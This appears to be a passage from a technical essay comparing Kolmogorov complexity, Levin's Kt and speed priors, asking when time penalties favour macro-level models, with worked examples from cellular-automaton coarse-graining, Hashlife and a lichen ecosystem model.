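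A fixed limit on computing time suits a device that must produce each forecast before a deadline, but somebody has to choose the limit in advance. Filan and colleagues compare their Kt-based prior with an older method by Vladimir Vovk that fixes a polynomial limit at the start. If the limit is n², for example, Vovk's method may fail on a source that needs n³ steps. The Kt-based prior covers both sources without a preset limit, but its guarantee is weaker for the slower one.

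Even with a hard time limit, the shortest program can be difficult to find. Anyone can check a proposed program by running it for t steps, but Goldberg and colleagues explain that no polynomial-time method can decide whether a sufficiently short program exists if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes a similar obstacle to calculating the probabilities in a time-bounded version of the Solomonoff prior. Its learning method avoids this obstacle because it only needs approximate samples from that prior.

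A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Combining 1,024 inputs with two-input AND gates takes 1,023 gates. The depth is 1,023 if the gates form a chain, but 10 if they are arranged like a knockout tournament. Circuit size therefore measures total work, while depth measures time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware.

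A prior based on circuit size would charge much more for computation than Kt does. A program can repeat an instruction a million times with a short loop, but a circuit needs a separate set of gates for each repetition. A circuit that directly computes 400 steps of Life on a grid of a million cells needs 400 million copies of the gates for the update rule. Its depth is only 400 times that of a single copy, because all the cells can update at once. A prior that charged for depth instead of size would therefore hardly penalise a simulation for covering a large area.

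Goldberg and colleagues describe a related measure called KT, which adds the running time to the program's length, whereas Kt adds the logarithm of the running time. In KT, the running time is the time needed to produce any one requested bit. They report that KT and circuit size are polynomially related, so neither can be large while the other is very small.

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures computing time without penalising it. In the simplest version, the logical depth of x is the running time of its shortest program. Strings of ones and random strings are both shallow, since their shortest programs run quickly. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to produce it.

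In the three-program example, the depth of x would be 4,096 steps, although a program two bits longer needs only 64. Bennett's full definition therefore considers all programs within a chosen number of bits of the shortest. Allowing two extra bits reduces the depth of x to 64 steps.

| Measure | Effect of doubling a program's running time |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity, Solomonoff prior | No charge |
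| Levin complexity | Adds 1 bit |
| Kt-based speed prior | Halves the weight, like 1 extra bit of length |
| Original speed prior | Halves the weight, like half an extra bit of length |
| Time bound, Kᵗ | No charge up to the limit, exclusion beyond it |
| Circuit size | Roughly doubles the cost if every step needs its own gates |
| Circuit depth | Doubles the cost if the extra steps have to follow the others, and adds little if they can run in parallel |
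| Logical depth | No charge, but doubles the depth if the program is the shortest |

### Running a program and finding it

Suppose a model of the office takes 1,000 bits and makes its forecast in a million steps. Its Kt score is about 1,020 bits, tiny compared with the video. An ordinary computer can run the model in a fraction of a second, but Levin search, starting from nothing, would need about 2¹⁰²⁰ steps to find it.

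Hutter's algorithm searches for faster programs while it solves a problem. It starts with any precise specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. It then looks through all possible proofs for one showing that another program always meets the specification within a stated time, and it spends most of its time running the fastest program it has found so far. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the best of these programs, provided their time bounds are quick to calculate.

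Hutter's algorithm adds only a constant to the length of the specification, so in principle a short program can become almost as fast as the best provable shortcut without containing that shortcut. But it first has to find the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the search may take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and Kt would add more than 1,000 bits for them, about as many as it would add if the proof were written into the program.

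A search that tries programs one at a time must also account for their running time. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, show that choosing programs by length alone and running each to the end can take infinitely long on average, even if every program eventually stops, because a few extremely slow programs dominate the average. They instead choose each program with probability proportional to $2^{-|p|}/t$, the same weights as in the Kt-based speed prior. This finds a given program after $2^{|p|}\,t$ steps on average, the same as Levin search. For the formula in the example, that is 2,048 steps. However, this method requires knowing roughly how long each program will take before running it.

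Chedid describes Solomonoff's 1985 proposal to shorten the search by building new programs from references to earlier solutions. A program made of five 200-bit routines takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch. With a library of 1,024 known routines, each reference takes 10 bits, so the program takes 50. Even if its running time stays the same, saving 950 bits makes the search 2⁹⁵⁰ times faster.

Achille and Soatto generalise this idea to AI agents that work on tasks with checkable answers. If past data D reduce the description length of a solution h, each bit saved halves the search time. At best,

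$$\log_2(\text{speed-up}) = I(h:D) = K(h) - K(h \mid D)$$

where K(h | D) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h when it has access to D. The data can be training examples or a hint in a prompt. Ten bits of relevant information make the search 1,024 times faster.

Achille and Soatto also derive a limit on how much past data can help with a new task. If one process q generates both, the saving in bits cannot exceed K(q). When a very short program generates all the tasks, there is little to learn from earlier ones, however many there are. They conclude that learning saves the most time in a complex world, which seems to go against the usual view that simplicity helps learning.

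The formula for the speed-up uses K, which ignores the time needed to extract information from the data. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how much past data could help, which a real learner may not reach. For example, a long output from a pseudorandom generator usually contains enough information to determine its 128-bit seed. According to the formula, seeing that output could make the search for the seed up to 2¹²⁸ times faster. But if the generator is secure, no practical method can recover the seed from the output.

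## How heavy must the charge for time be before a macro-level model wins?

The charge must be much heavier than the logarithmic one in Levin complexity (Kt). Kt adds only one bit each time the running time doubles, so even an enormous saving in time offsets at most a few hundred bits of extra program. A macro-level model's catalogue of objects is usually far longer than that. A fixed charge for every step, or a hard limit on steps, can make the macro-level model win.

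### The break-even condition

Suppose a micro-level and a macro-level program describe the same data. For each program, let L be its length, t its running time, and E its prediction error in bits, which is the length of the second part of the two-part code. Under the Kt-based speed prior, the total cost is L + E + log₂ t. The macro-level program wins if

$$(L_{\text{macro}} - L_{\text{micro}}) + (E_{\text{macro}} - E_{\text{micro}}) < \log_2 \frac{t_{\text{micro}}}{t_{\text{macro}}}$$

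The left side is the number of extra bits the macro-level model needs, and the right side is the number of bits its speed saves. A model that runs a thousand times faster can use about 10 extra bits and still win, and one that runs a million times faster can use about 20.

Under Schmidhuber's original prior, one extra bit of program length counts as much as two doublings of running time. Each bit of prediction error counts the same, because the program has to contain the corrections. Running a thousand times faster, which is about ten doublings, therefore offsets only about 5 extra bits of length and corrections combined.

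### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a micro-level program has 2,000 bits and takes 10³⁰ steps. A macro-level program has 1,000,000 bits and takes 10⁹ steps. Both reproduce a record of 100 million bits without error.

The macro-level program is 10²¹ times faster, which reduces its charge for time by log₂(10²¹), or about 70 bits. But it is also 998,000 bits longer, so the micro-level program wins by a wide margin. The macro-level program would win only if the micro-level program took more than about 10³⁰⁰'⁴³⁷ steps.

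A more realistic number of steps changes little. A simulation that updates each of the 10²⁷ air molecules in an office every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) for a year needs about 3 × 10⁴⁹ updates, for which Kt adds about 164 bits. Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* uses the limit that energy sets on the speed of computation to estimate that the observable universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. Kt adds about 399 bits for a program that takes 10¹²⁰ steps. But Lloyd's figure assumes a quantum computer, and an ordinary one might need vastly more steps to simulate the same universe.

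The Kt-based speed prior can average over all possible microstates without a single program that tries them all, which would take exponentially long, because it already adds up the weights of many programs. If each program contains one microstate and runs it once, their combined weight is their combined weight in the Solomonoff prior divided by the time for a single run. So the logarithmic charge doesn't rule out the average over microstates, although calculating the prior would still take absurdly long. Under Schmidhuber's original prior, if a microstate takes n bits, the same sum is smaller by a further factor of 2ⁿ because each of those bits counts double. The micro-level program would then have to generate a suitable microstate from a short seed.

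Prediction error makes things worse for the macro-level model. If it loses just a thousandth of a bit per image compared with the micro-level program, the loss cancels its 70-bit time advantage after 70,000 images, or about 47 minutes at 25 images a second. The time advantage doesn't grow if both programs need a fixed number of steps per image, because the ratio of their running times stays the same. The theorem by Filan and colleagues that slow programs lose out in the long run doesn't help here, since it applies only when the slow program's running time grows at a faster rate.

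### Linear prices and hard limits

With a linear price, every step costs the same number of bits, c, and a program's total is L + E + c·t. The break-even price in the example is

$$c = \frac{998{,}000}{10^{30} - 10^9} \approx 10^{-24} \text{ bits per step}$$

At any higher charge for time, the macro-level program beats the micro-level one. Such a small charge is enough because it applies to the micro-level program 10³⁰ times.

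Under a linear charge, a macro-level program that takes s fewer steps per image than the micro-level program also saves c·s bits on every image, so its saving grows as data accumulate. In the long run it wins if its extra prediction error per image is less than c·s bits, however long its catalogue of objects is, because the catalogue adds to its total only once.

A hard limit of 10¹⁵ steps rules out the micro-level program, so the macro-level program wins regardless of its extra length. On a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, the macro-level program finishes in a microsecond and the micro-level program in about 32 million years. Any real device with a deadline therefore cannot use the micro-level program, even if a prior with a logarithmic charge for time would rank it first.

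The table adds a third program, which contains the whole record of 100 million bits and copies it out in 100 million steps. Totals are in bits.

| Charge for time | Micro-level | Macro-level | Copy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Micro-level |
| Logarithmic (Kt) | 2,100 | 1,000,030 | 100,000,027 | Micro-level |
| Original speed prior | 4,100 | 2,000,030 | 200,000,027 | Micro-level |
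| 10⁻²⁶ bits per step | 12,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Micro-level |
| 10⁻²² bits per step | 100,002,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Macro-level |
| 1 bit per step | 10³⁰ | 1,001,000,000 | 200,000,000 | Copy |
| Limit of 10¹⁵ steps | Excluded | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | Macro-level |
| Limit of 5 × 10⁸ steps | Excluded | Excluded | 100,000,000 | Copy |

The macro-level program wins at every charge between about 10⁻²⁴ and 0.1 bits per step. This range is wide, but it depends on the numbers in the example, and the theory gives no reason to choose a charge within it. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger points out that most speed priors have a parameter that balances speed against simplicity, and someone has to set it correctly. He suggests using circuit size instead, since the number of gates measures both the work done and, in effect, the length of the description.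 But he knows of no reason why the balance this gives should be the right one.

### What happens if the charge is too heavy?

A program that copies out the record can't predict the next image. More generally, a very heavy charge for time favours lookup tables, which store an answer for every case in the training data and have none for new cases. It also favours unrolled loops. If no list in the training data has more than ten numbers, a program can add up each list with ten separate instructions and save the time a loop spends checking whether it has finished, but it then gives the wrong answer for a list of eleven.

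Hubinger illustrates the problem using perfect spheres bouncing around inside a cube. During training, most spheres hit only their close neighbours. The shortest program applies one general collision rule to every pair. A faster program checks only the pairs that are close together in the training data. It works until the spheres mix, and then spheres that should collide pass through each other.

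With 1,000 spheres, there are 499,500 pairs to check at each moment. Suppose the fast program checks only 5,000 of them and contains a list of those pairs, which takes 100,000 bits at 20 bits per pair. The program runs about 100 times faster, but this saves less than 7 bits under Kt, so the general rule would still win. Over a million moments of training data, the fast program skips about 5 × 10¹¹ checks, so under a linear charge it wins if the charge per check is more than about 2 × 10⁻⁷ bits.

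A program can also take a good shortcut by dividing the cube into small cells, keeping track of which spheres are in each cell, and checking for collisions only between spheres in the same or neighbouring cells. That takes more code than checking every pair but far less than the list, and it still works after the spheres mix. A moderate charge could favour this version. More varied training data would help too, as Hubinger points out, because a program that ignores distant pairs makes mistakes once the data include enough mixing.

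A commenter on the essay objected that lookup tables aren't always fastest. In a circuit, finding one entry among a million takes about 20 layers of two-way choices, whereas telling whether a number is odd requires only its last binary digit. The commenter proposed charging for wires as well. If signals take time to travel and every entry takes up space, a large table is slow because some of its entries are far away. In three dimensions, the distance grows with the cube root of the number of entries, so a table with a billion entries would be roughly 1,000 entries across.

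Neural networks provide some evidence about heavy charges for time, but it is hard to interpret. In double descent, a network's errors on new data fall as the network grows, rise to a peak when it is just large enough to fit all its training data, and then fall again. If size stands in for computing time, choosing the fastest network that fits the data means choosing one near the peak. Hubinger counts this against speed priors, but he also notes that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a charge for depth alone might do little harm. A commenter replied that double descent experiments vary the width, which barely affects a network's speed. So double descent is probably a stronger argument against choosing the smallest network than against choosing a fast one.

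### Programs that search for other programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that a prior can charge more for time than its formula suggests. Suppose we want a program with some property that is easy to describe and quick to check, such as dividing a large network into two parts with few links between them. That program may be long, but a much shorter one could consist of the test and an instruction to search for something that passes it.

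Let a prior charge one bit per bit of length and α bits per doubling of time. A program of |p| bits that runs for t steps then costs |p| + α log₂ t. Levin search finds it in about $2^{|p|}\,t$ steps, so a search program of s bits costs

$$s + \alpha\,(|p| + \log_2 t)$$

The search program has the lower total charge whenever s is less than (1 − α)|p|. If α is below 1, this holds for every long enough program with a short test.

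In Christiano's example, α is one half, so a program's penalty rises by one bit each time its running time quadruples. A program with 1,000 bits and 2²⁰⁰⁰ steps has a penalty of 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 bits. Levin search finds it in 2³⁰⁰⁰ steps, for a penalty of 1,500 bits plus the few bits in the search program. The prior therefore favours the search, which selects its result by length plus the full logarithm of running time.

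Schmidhuber's original speed prior has this ratio, since it weighs length twice as heavily as the logarithm of time. In problems with short tests, the choice under this prior may therefore depend on a search that works like the Kt-based prior.

When α is 1, as in Kt, brute-force search gains nothing over writing the answer down. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *exorcizing the speed prior* that a smarter search might gain nothing either. Demski assumes the smarter search would need extra built-in knowledge, and the bits for it would cancel the saving.

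A commenter's counterexample is a system of 1,000 linear equations, generated by a short rule, with 1,000 unknowns that are each 0 or 1. Brute force takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, and writing down the solution takes 1,000 bits. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, takes roughly a billion steps. That adds 30 bits, plus the length of a short program, which is the same for any number of unknowns.

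Christiano also considers smarter searches. Suppose a local search, which improves a candidate through small changes, can find a 1,000-bit program in 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. The search then has a Kt of about 500 bits, while the program it finds has a Kt of at least 1,000. If the search always works this well, each bit of a program's length effectively adds half a bit to the penalty, while each doubling of its running time still adds a whole bit. This doubles the penalty for time relative to length, and a better search would increase it further.

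Hubinger thinks an inner search could have the opposite effect, because the fastest way to search for a program is to take whichever one is easiest to find, rather than look for the fastest one, and the easiest to find is likely to be simple. The two arguments assume different kinds of search, so they don't strictly contradict each other. In both cases the final choice depends on how the inner search works, which may be hard to infer from the outer prior's formula.

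Delegation has little room to help the macro-level model in the worked example. A program could use the laws of physics to search for a fast program that agrees with the particle simulation. But a program that contains the laws is already 2,000 bits long, and the direct simulation has a total Kt of only 2,100 bits, so the code for the search and the charge for its running time would have to fit into the remaining 100 bits. Delegation can help much more when the direct simulation is so slow that its running time adds millions of bits to its Kt.

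### Quantum mechanics is short but slow

The simulation may well be that slow if it follows quantum mechanics exactly. The state of n qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers to write down, and known classical methods for simulating an arbitrary quantum system exactly take a number of steps that grows exponentially with its size. If each of the 10²⁷ molecules in the office counts as just one qubit, the simulation takes at least 2 to the power 10²⁷ steps. Even the logarithmic charge is then at least 10²⁷ bits, so the macro-level program, with its million bits, wins.

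Hubinger turns this into an objection to speed priors. The equations of the standard model fit on a single page, but they are notoriously hard to simulate. Physicists know many approximations that give nearly the same results much faster, but there is no sign that nature uses any of them. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hubinger adopts here, nature even computes every branch of the wave function. A speed prior would lead us to expect such shortcuts, so the Solomonoff prior seems better suited to fundamental physics.

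The objection is strong against the idea that the world itself is a fast program, but weaker against penalising a predictor for computing time, since even a predictor that knows the exact laws can't use them to track 10²⁷ molecules. Physicists use exact quantum mechanics for a few particles and approximations for larger systems. A time-penalised prior would probably favour the same combination. The predictor could still learn the exact laws from data on a hydrogen atom, because simulating one exactly takes little computation.

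Approximations also change the comparison with the macro-level model. Molecular simulations often treat atoms as small classical bodies with forces between them, and the number of steps grows only moderately with the number of atoms. If the rules for such an approximation take 50,000 bits, the program is still far shorter than the million-bit furniture program, and Kt again adds under 200 bits for its running time. The logarithmic charge may therefore favour approximate particles over both exact quantum mechanics and the furniture program. This depends on how short and how accurate the approximation can be, which nobody has measured for an office.

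Hubinger's own reply to the objection is that things at higher levels may differ from fundamental physics. A brain has a large memory but performs each step slowly, so it can store information more easily than it can carry out long chains of calculation. Evolution also favours saving energy, and faster computations usually use less of it. A speed prior might therefore predict people and animals well even if it predicts electrons badly. This seems plausible for the computations inside a brain, but the argument gives no reason to expect a speed prior to predict a falling chair well, because chairs did not evolve to be efficient.

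### Schmidhuber's predictions about physics

Schmidhuber did apply the speed prior to the world itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, adopts the engineer Konrad Zuse's idea that a deterministic computation, such as a cellular automaton, produces the universe. He then assumes that the history of the universe is a sample from the speed prior or a similar distribution. This is a much stronger assumption than that a predictor should prefer fast models. Besides the claim that the universe will not get many times older, he makes three predictions:

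- apparent randomness in physics comes from a fast pseudorandom generator that nobody has discovered yet;
- large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would take too many computing resources;
- algorithms that depend on truly random inputs from their surroundings will not scale well.

The prediction about randomness covers beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at an apparently random moment. If Schmidhuber is right, the decays of widely separated neutrons follow a common pattern, and so do measurements on entangled particles. He suggested re-examining the data, but no one has found a generator that produces such a pattern. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because a pattern can be very hard to spot. Even the sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 100 is hard to recognise from only 7, 19, 54 and 57. Schmidhuber accepts that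 an experiment could confirm the prediction but might never refute it.

Quantum computing is a better test, and the trend is against him. In *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a circuit on 64 qubits, with 12 more to detect errors, and collected 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. They estimate that the leading classical methods could not feasibly do the same. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists a 65-qubit experiment that also went beyond classical methods.

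Such results don't always last. According to *QSim-Arena* (2026), better classical methods have repeatedly narrowed the lead of quantum experiments, including one with 127 qubits and another with up to 567. In an earlier version of Martiel and colleagues' experiment, the circuit ran along an open line of qubits, and another group simulated it in about 159 hours of computing time on a graphics processor. Martiel and colleagues then closed the line into a loop, which blocks that method.

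The speed prior's penalty depends on the total time needed to compute the history of the universe. If that already takes about 10¹²⁰ steps, or 2³⁹⁹, another 2⁶⁴ steps for a 64-qubit quantum computer make no noticeable difference. The extra work would double the total only at around 400 qubits, and each further qubit would then roughly halve the probability. On this rough estimate, experiments with 64 or 65 qubits don't test the speed prior's prediction, whether or not classical methods can match them. A test would need a machine with well over 400 reliable qubits, running a calculation with no classical shortcut.

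Such machines are getting closer. *'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Quantinuum's Helios processor reached a failure rate of 0.0005%. The result suggests that reliable quantum computers may need far fewer qubits than researchers had thought.

In a later lecture, published by Serious Science as *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber allows that quantum computers may work well for simulating quantum systems, but not for breaking cryptographic codes. This exception is hard to reconcile with his argument, because simulating a quantum system on a classical computer can take as many steps as breaking a code.

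The prediction also depends on the reference machine. Schmidhuber measures time on a classical computer, where simulating each extra qubit can double the work. On a quantum reference machine, a quantum computation would take about as many steps as the device performs, so the speed prior would give no reason to expect the computation to fail.

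## When can a system be predicted from coarse variables at lower cost?

Coarse variables reduce the computation needed for prediction when their present values are enough to work out their future values. If every step of the forecast also needs the states of individual cells or particles, the coarse variables save no computation. So even a prior that heavily penalises computing time favours a macro-level model only if the system has coarse variables that can be forecast without that detail.

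The lone glider in the Game of Life met this condition: summarising and then updating gave the same result as updating and then summarising. In general, let f be the true rule, P the map from detailed states to summaries, and g the rule for updating summaries. If one step of g covers T steps of f, then every detailed state a has to satisfy

$$P(f^T(a)) = g(P(a))$$

Two detailed states with the same summary now must therefore have the same summary later, because g gives only one output for each input. When the condition holds, one can summarise the starting state once and predict later summaries without the details.

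### Counting cars

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006), in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, looked for such summaries in the 256 elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a single row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, and a rule assigns a next colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

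Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic. Black cells are cars and white cells are empty road. At each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise it waits. Suppose we divide the road into blocks of two cells, record only how many cars each block contains, and want to predict those counts two steps later.

If the next block is full, no car can enter it, because its rear car can't move in the first step and still occupies the entrance when the second step begins. If the next block has room, exactly one car enters it, provided there is a car in the block behind. The entrance is either free already or becomes free after one step, and there is no time for a second car to follow. The counts therefore determine the later counts, wherever the cars are within their blocks. For example, with 1 for a car and 0 for empty road:

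```
start     11 11 00 10 00     counts  2 2 0 1 0
step 1    11 10 10 01 00
step 2    11 01 01 00 10     counts  2 1 1 0 1
```

If we instead record only whether each block contains any cars, we can't always predict which blocks will contain cars later. The roads 00 11 00 and 00 10 00 have the same summary, but after two steps the middle block still contains a car on the first road and is empty on the second.

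The model that counts cars in two-cell blocks has half as many units as rule 184 and updates them half as often, so it needs a quarter of the updates. Blocks of N cells reduce the number of updates by a factor of N², which saves 2 log₂ N bits under Levin complexity (Kt), or 2 bits here. But a full table for the new rule has 27 entries with three possible values each, which takes about 43 bits, compared with 8 for rule 184. Kt would therefore probably not favour the counts. A penalty linear in computing time would favour them on a long enough road if only the counts had to be predicted.

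### Searching for summaries

A block of N cells has 2ᴺ possible contents, and a two-colour summary assigns black or white to each of them. There are 14 candidate summaries for blocks of two cells, 254 for blocks of three and 65,534 for blocks of four, excluding the two that give every block the same colour. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested them all and also ran a search that allows more colours. The search merges two block contents, then merges any others that the condition requires, until the condition holds or only one colour is left. Trying every starting pair is certain to find a summary if one exists for that block size.

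They found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including some whose behaviour looks random, such as rule 146. If we divide its cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Large black regions therefore shrink at a steady rate, however irregular the small-scale pattern is. The 16 rules without a known summary are 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left and right, black and white, or both.

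The figure of 240 needs some caution because a rule can fully satisfy the condition with a summary that is almost useless. Rule 110 is an example. Its moving patterns can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour. But one summary that satisfies the condition marks a block of five cells black if it contains 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so every block is white after the first step.

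Rule 110 also has summaries that keep much more detail, but they simplify little. With blocks of six cells, 63 colours can replace the 64 possible contents. With blocks of twelve, 1,131 of the 4,096 possible contents (about 28%) become unnecessary. These summaries only merge contents that make no difference in the long run, so the resulting automaton is as complex as rule 110.

Albert and Culik's 14-colour automaton, which can also carry out any computation, has a more object-like summary. One of its coarse versions has four colours that never change, and these represent three kinds of persistent structure. However, this result depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in a part of the rule table that Albert and Culik had left open.

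With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules have a two-colour summary, compared with one in 16 million randomly chosen four-colour rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to the simplicity of the underlying rule. For blocks of four cells, the full update table has 16,384 bits, but a short program can generate it from the 8 bits of the original rule. They conjecture, without proof, that almost every cellular automaton has a summary at a large enough scale, though such a summary may not be useful. In experiments with random rules of limited complexity, simpler tables had summaries more often, even when each colour had to cover half of a block's possible contents.

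### Details that matter and details that don't

If two block contents lead to exactly the same later states, a summary can merge them without losing any information about those states. But a valid summary can also leave out details that strongly affect individual cells later on. In rule 146, for example, replacing one block that isn't all black with another such block can change the pattern over an ever wider area without changing the summary. A summary can turn a complex rule into a simple one only by leaving out details of this second kind.

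Under a simplicity prior, corrections for everything the blocks leave out add to the total length. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an extreme case, an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells. The rule 128 part is easy to predict on its own, but predicting it doesn't help anyone who needs the rule 110 part. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which summaries are valid, while the choice among them depends partly on what the observer is interested in.

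### A faster search

Blocks of seven cells have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible two-colour summaries, and checking them all at a millisecond each would take more than 10²⁷ years. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, instead assign colours to block contents one at a time and drop a partial assignment as soon as it violates the condition. One assignment often forces others, which shortens the search further. For blocks of four cells, this method reduced the number of comparisons from 16.7 billion to about 80 million.

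Song and Grochow used a laptop to find every case, for blocks of up to seven cells, in which one elementary rule is a coarse version of another. Blocks of five and six cells added 56 cases, and blocks of seven added none. The search found no summary for twenty rules, including 16 that had none before and four for which Israeli and Goldenfeld had found one. It covered only two-colour summaries, so those four may need more colours or larger blocks. Nobody has a general method for proving that a rule has no summary at any block size.

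The amount of computation needed to find a summary can depend heavily on luck in the search order. In one search with blocks of seven cells, two standard orderings took 1.35 million and 241,000 comparisons, but the search took 60 when Song and Grochow happened to start with the content 1010101. A real learner has to do this search, but Kt and the speed priors don't count it.

These experiments require the condition to hold exactly for every starting state. According to *Cellular Automata* (2026), physicists usually ask only whether a block's density or majority colour approximately follows some simpler rule, which may include randomness. This weaker requirement makes useful summaries much easier to find but allows some prediction error.

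The results may also depend on most elementary rules erasing information. A reversible rule can produce every pattern, so it has no trivial summary like the one for 01010. Quantum cellular automata are reversible by definition, and Trezzini, Bisio and Perinotti (2024), in *Renormalisation of quantum cellular automata*, found that very few of the simplest ones have a coarse version when the cells are grouped in pairs. They think this is probably because the cells and blocks are small, so larger blocks might allow more coarse versions.

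### What does one want to predict?

A summary that gives every state the same value predicts its own future perfectly. Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, use this example to argue that self-prediction is not enough. Their framework, state space compression, starts from a quantity that somebody wants to predict and uses three maps:

- π compresses the detailed starting state into a summary;
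- φ evolves the summary forward in time;
- ρ reads out a prediction of the chosen quantity from the summary.

The best choice of maps minimises

$$\kappa\,C + \alpha\,E$$

where C is the computing cost and E is the average prediction error over future times. The weights κ and α say how much each matters. C can include the cost of measuring the system in the first place. If C is running time, this resembles a linear charge for time, but without a separate term for program length. The summary no longer has to predict itself exactly, since a small error may be worth a large saving.

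Suppose we want to predict where the centre of a flock of 1,000 birds will be. The detailed state consists of 6,000 numbers, three for each bird's position and three for its velocity. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that 15 numbers might be enough, describing the flock's centre, total momentum and rough shape. But those 15 numbers would barely help predict which bird will be at the front.

The best summary doesn't have to contain the quantity of interest. In another of their examples, a partition slides slowly through a cylinder with gas on both sides, and the goal is to predict the gas temperatures and pressures. The partition's speed and the starting conditions are fixed in advance, so the summary needs only the partition's position, from which the readout map calculates the temperatures and pressures.

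A simplicity prior has to predict the whole data stream rather than a chosen quantity, which for the office camera means predicting every pixel. If the images are too blurred to show faces, the best model can leave faces out. With a sharper camera, leaving them out would increase the prediction error, and variables that were good enough for the blurred images might no longer be worth using.

### Is a lichen a good variable?

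Biologists face a similar choice when they decide what to count as an organism. A lichen is a community of fungi and algae, and one could treat either the whole lichen or its members as the organisms. In *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016) approach this choice by asking which units give accurate forecasts with little computation.

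Libby and colleagues simulated two species of algae and two of fungi, which could live alone or combine into lichens. The detailed model tracked 12 populations: the four free-living species, four types of lichen cell (a paired alga and fungus) and four types of lichen community. They built between one and five summary variables, each a weighted sum of the 12 populations, and used standard equations for competing species to model how these variables changed over time. They aimed to predict what share of all algae and fungi belonged to one particular species of each.

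Most of the best summary variables were mixtures that biologists would not recognise as organisms. With three variables, two closely followed a free-living alga and a free-living fungus, but the third was a complicated combination. Using more variables improved the predictions but required more computation. By the paper's formula, a 450-step forecast takes about 62,000 arithmetic operations with five variables and about 2,300 with one. As the weight on computation increased, the best number of variables fell from five to one.

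Libby and colleagues then compared only the familiar units, using the same number of variables for each so that the amount of computation was equal. When all the species competed for the same resources, the free-living fungi and algae gave the best predictions. Lichens did better when they had a separate and much larger supply. When the aim was to predict the number of predators, which ate whole lichen communities, the communities were the best units. This is only one simulated ecosystem with restricted types of equation, but it shows that even a fixed set of physical processes need not have one best set of objects.

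### Hashlife

Some algorithms save time without using coarse variables. In 1984 Bill Gosper published Hashlife, an algorithm that can simulate the Game of Life far faster than updating every cell at every step. It loses no detail and has no variables for gliders.

Gosper's *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984) divides the grid into squares whose sides are powers of two. Each square larger than a single cell consists of four squares half as wide. The program stores squares with the same contents only once, so an empty grid 2³² cells wide takes 33 stored squares, one for each size.

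The program also stores each square's future. Influences in Life travel at most one cell per step, so the contents of a 4-by-4 square determine its central 2-by-2 square one step later. Each doubling of the square's width doubles the number of steps, so a 256-by-256 square determines its central 128-by-128 square 64 steps later. The program calculates a large square's future by combining 13 results for squares half its width. If a square with the same contents appears again, anywhere on the grid or at any later time, the program looks up the stored result.

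Rokicki (2006), in *An Algorithm for Compressing Space and Time*, tested the method on a breeder, a pattern whose population grows with the square of the time. His program computed the exact population after a trillion steps, about 1.3 × 10²¹ live cells, in less than a second. Simulating the pattern one step at a time would have taken more than 10³² cell updates, even counting only live cells.

Hashlife reuses the squares in which gliders appear, but it treats each position of a glider within a square as a different pattern. An 8-by-8 square can contain a glider travelling in one direction at 36 positions and in four shapes, which makes 144 different squares. Nothing in the program marks these as the same object, whereas a macro-level model would represent them as one object with variables for position and shape.

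A prior that penalises computing time linearly, or sets a hard limit on it, could easily favour Hashlife over direct simulation. Under Kt, even the breeder's enormous speed-up saves only about 80 bits, which is probably less than the extra code adds. That code is still short compared with a large catalogue of objects, because the program builds its store of squares while it runs.

Other exact shortcuts come from algebra. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. These updates combine so that a cell's colour after 1,024 steps depends only on the starting colours of the two cells 1,024 places away. One comparison therefore replaces about a million updates. *Quasi-Linear Cellular Automata* (Moore, 1997) extends such shortcuts to several wider families of rules. Even rule 110 allows a modest shortcut, because many patterns can't occur after the first few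 steps. From then on, a lookup table for blocks of 21 cells needs only about 3% of its entries.

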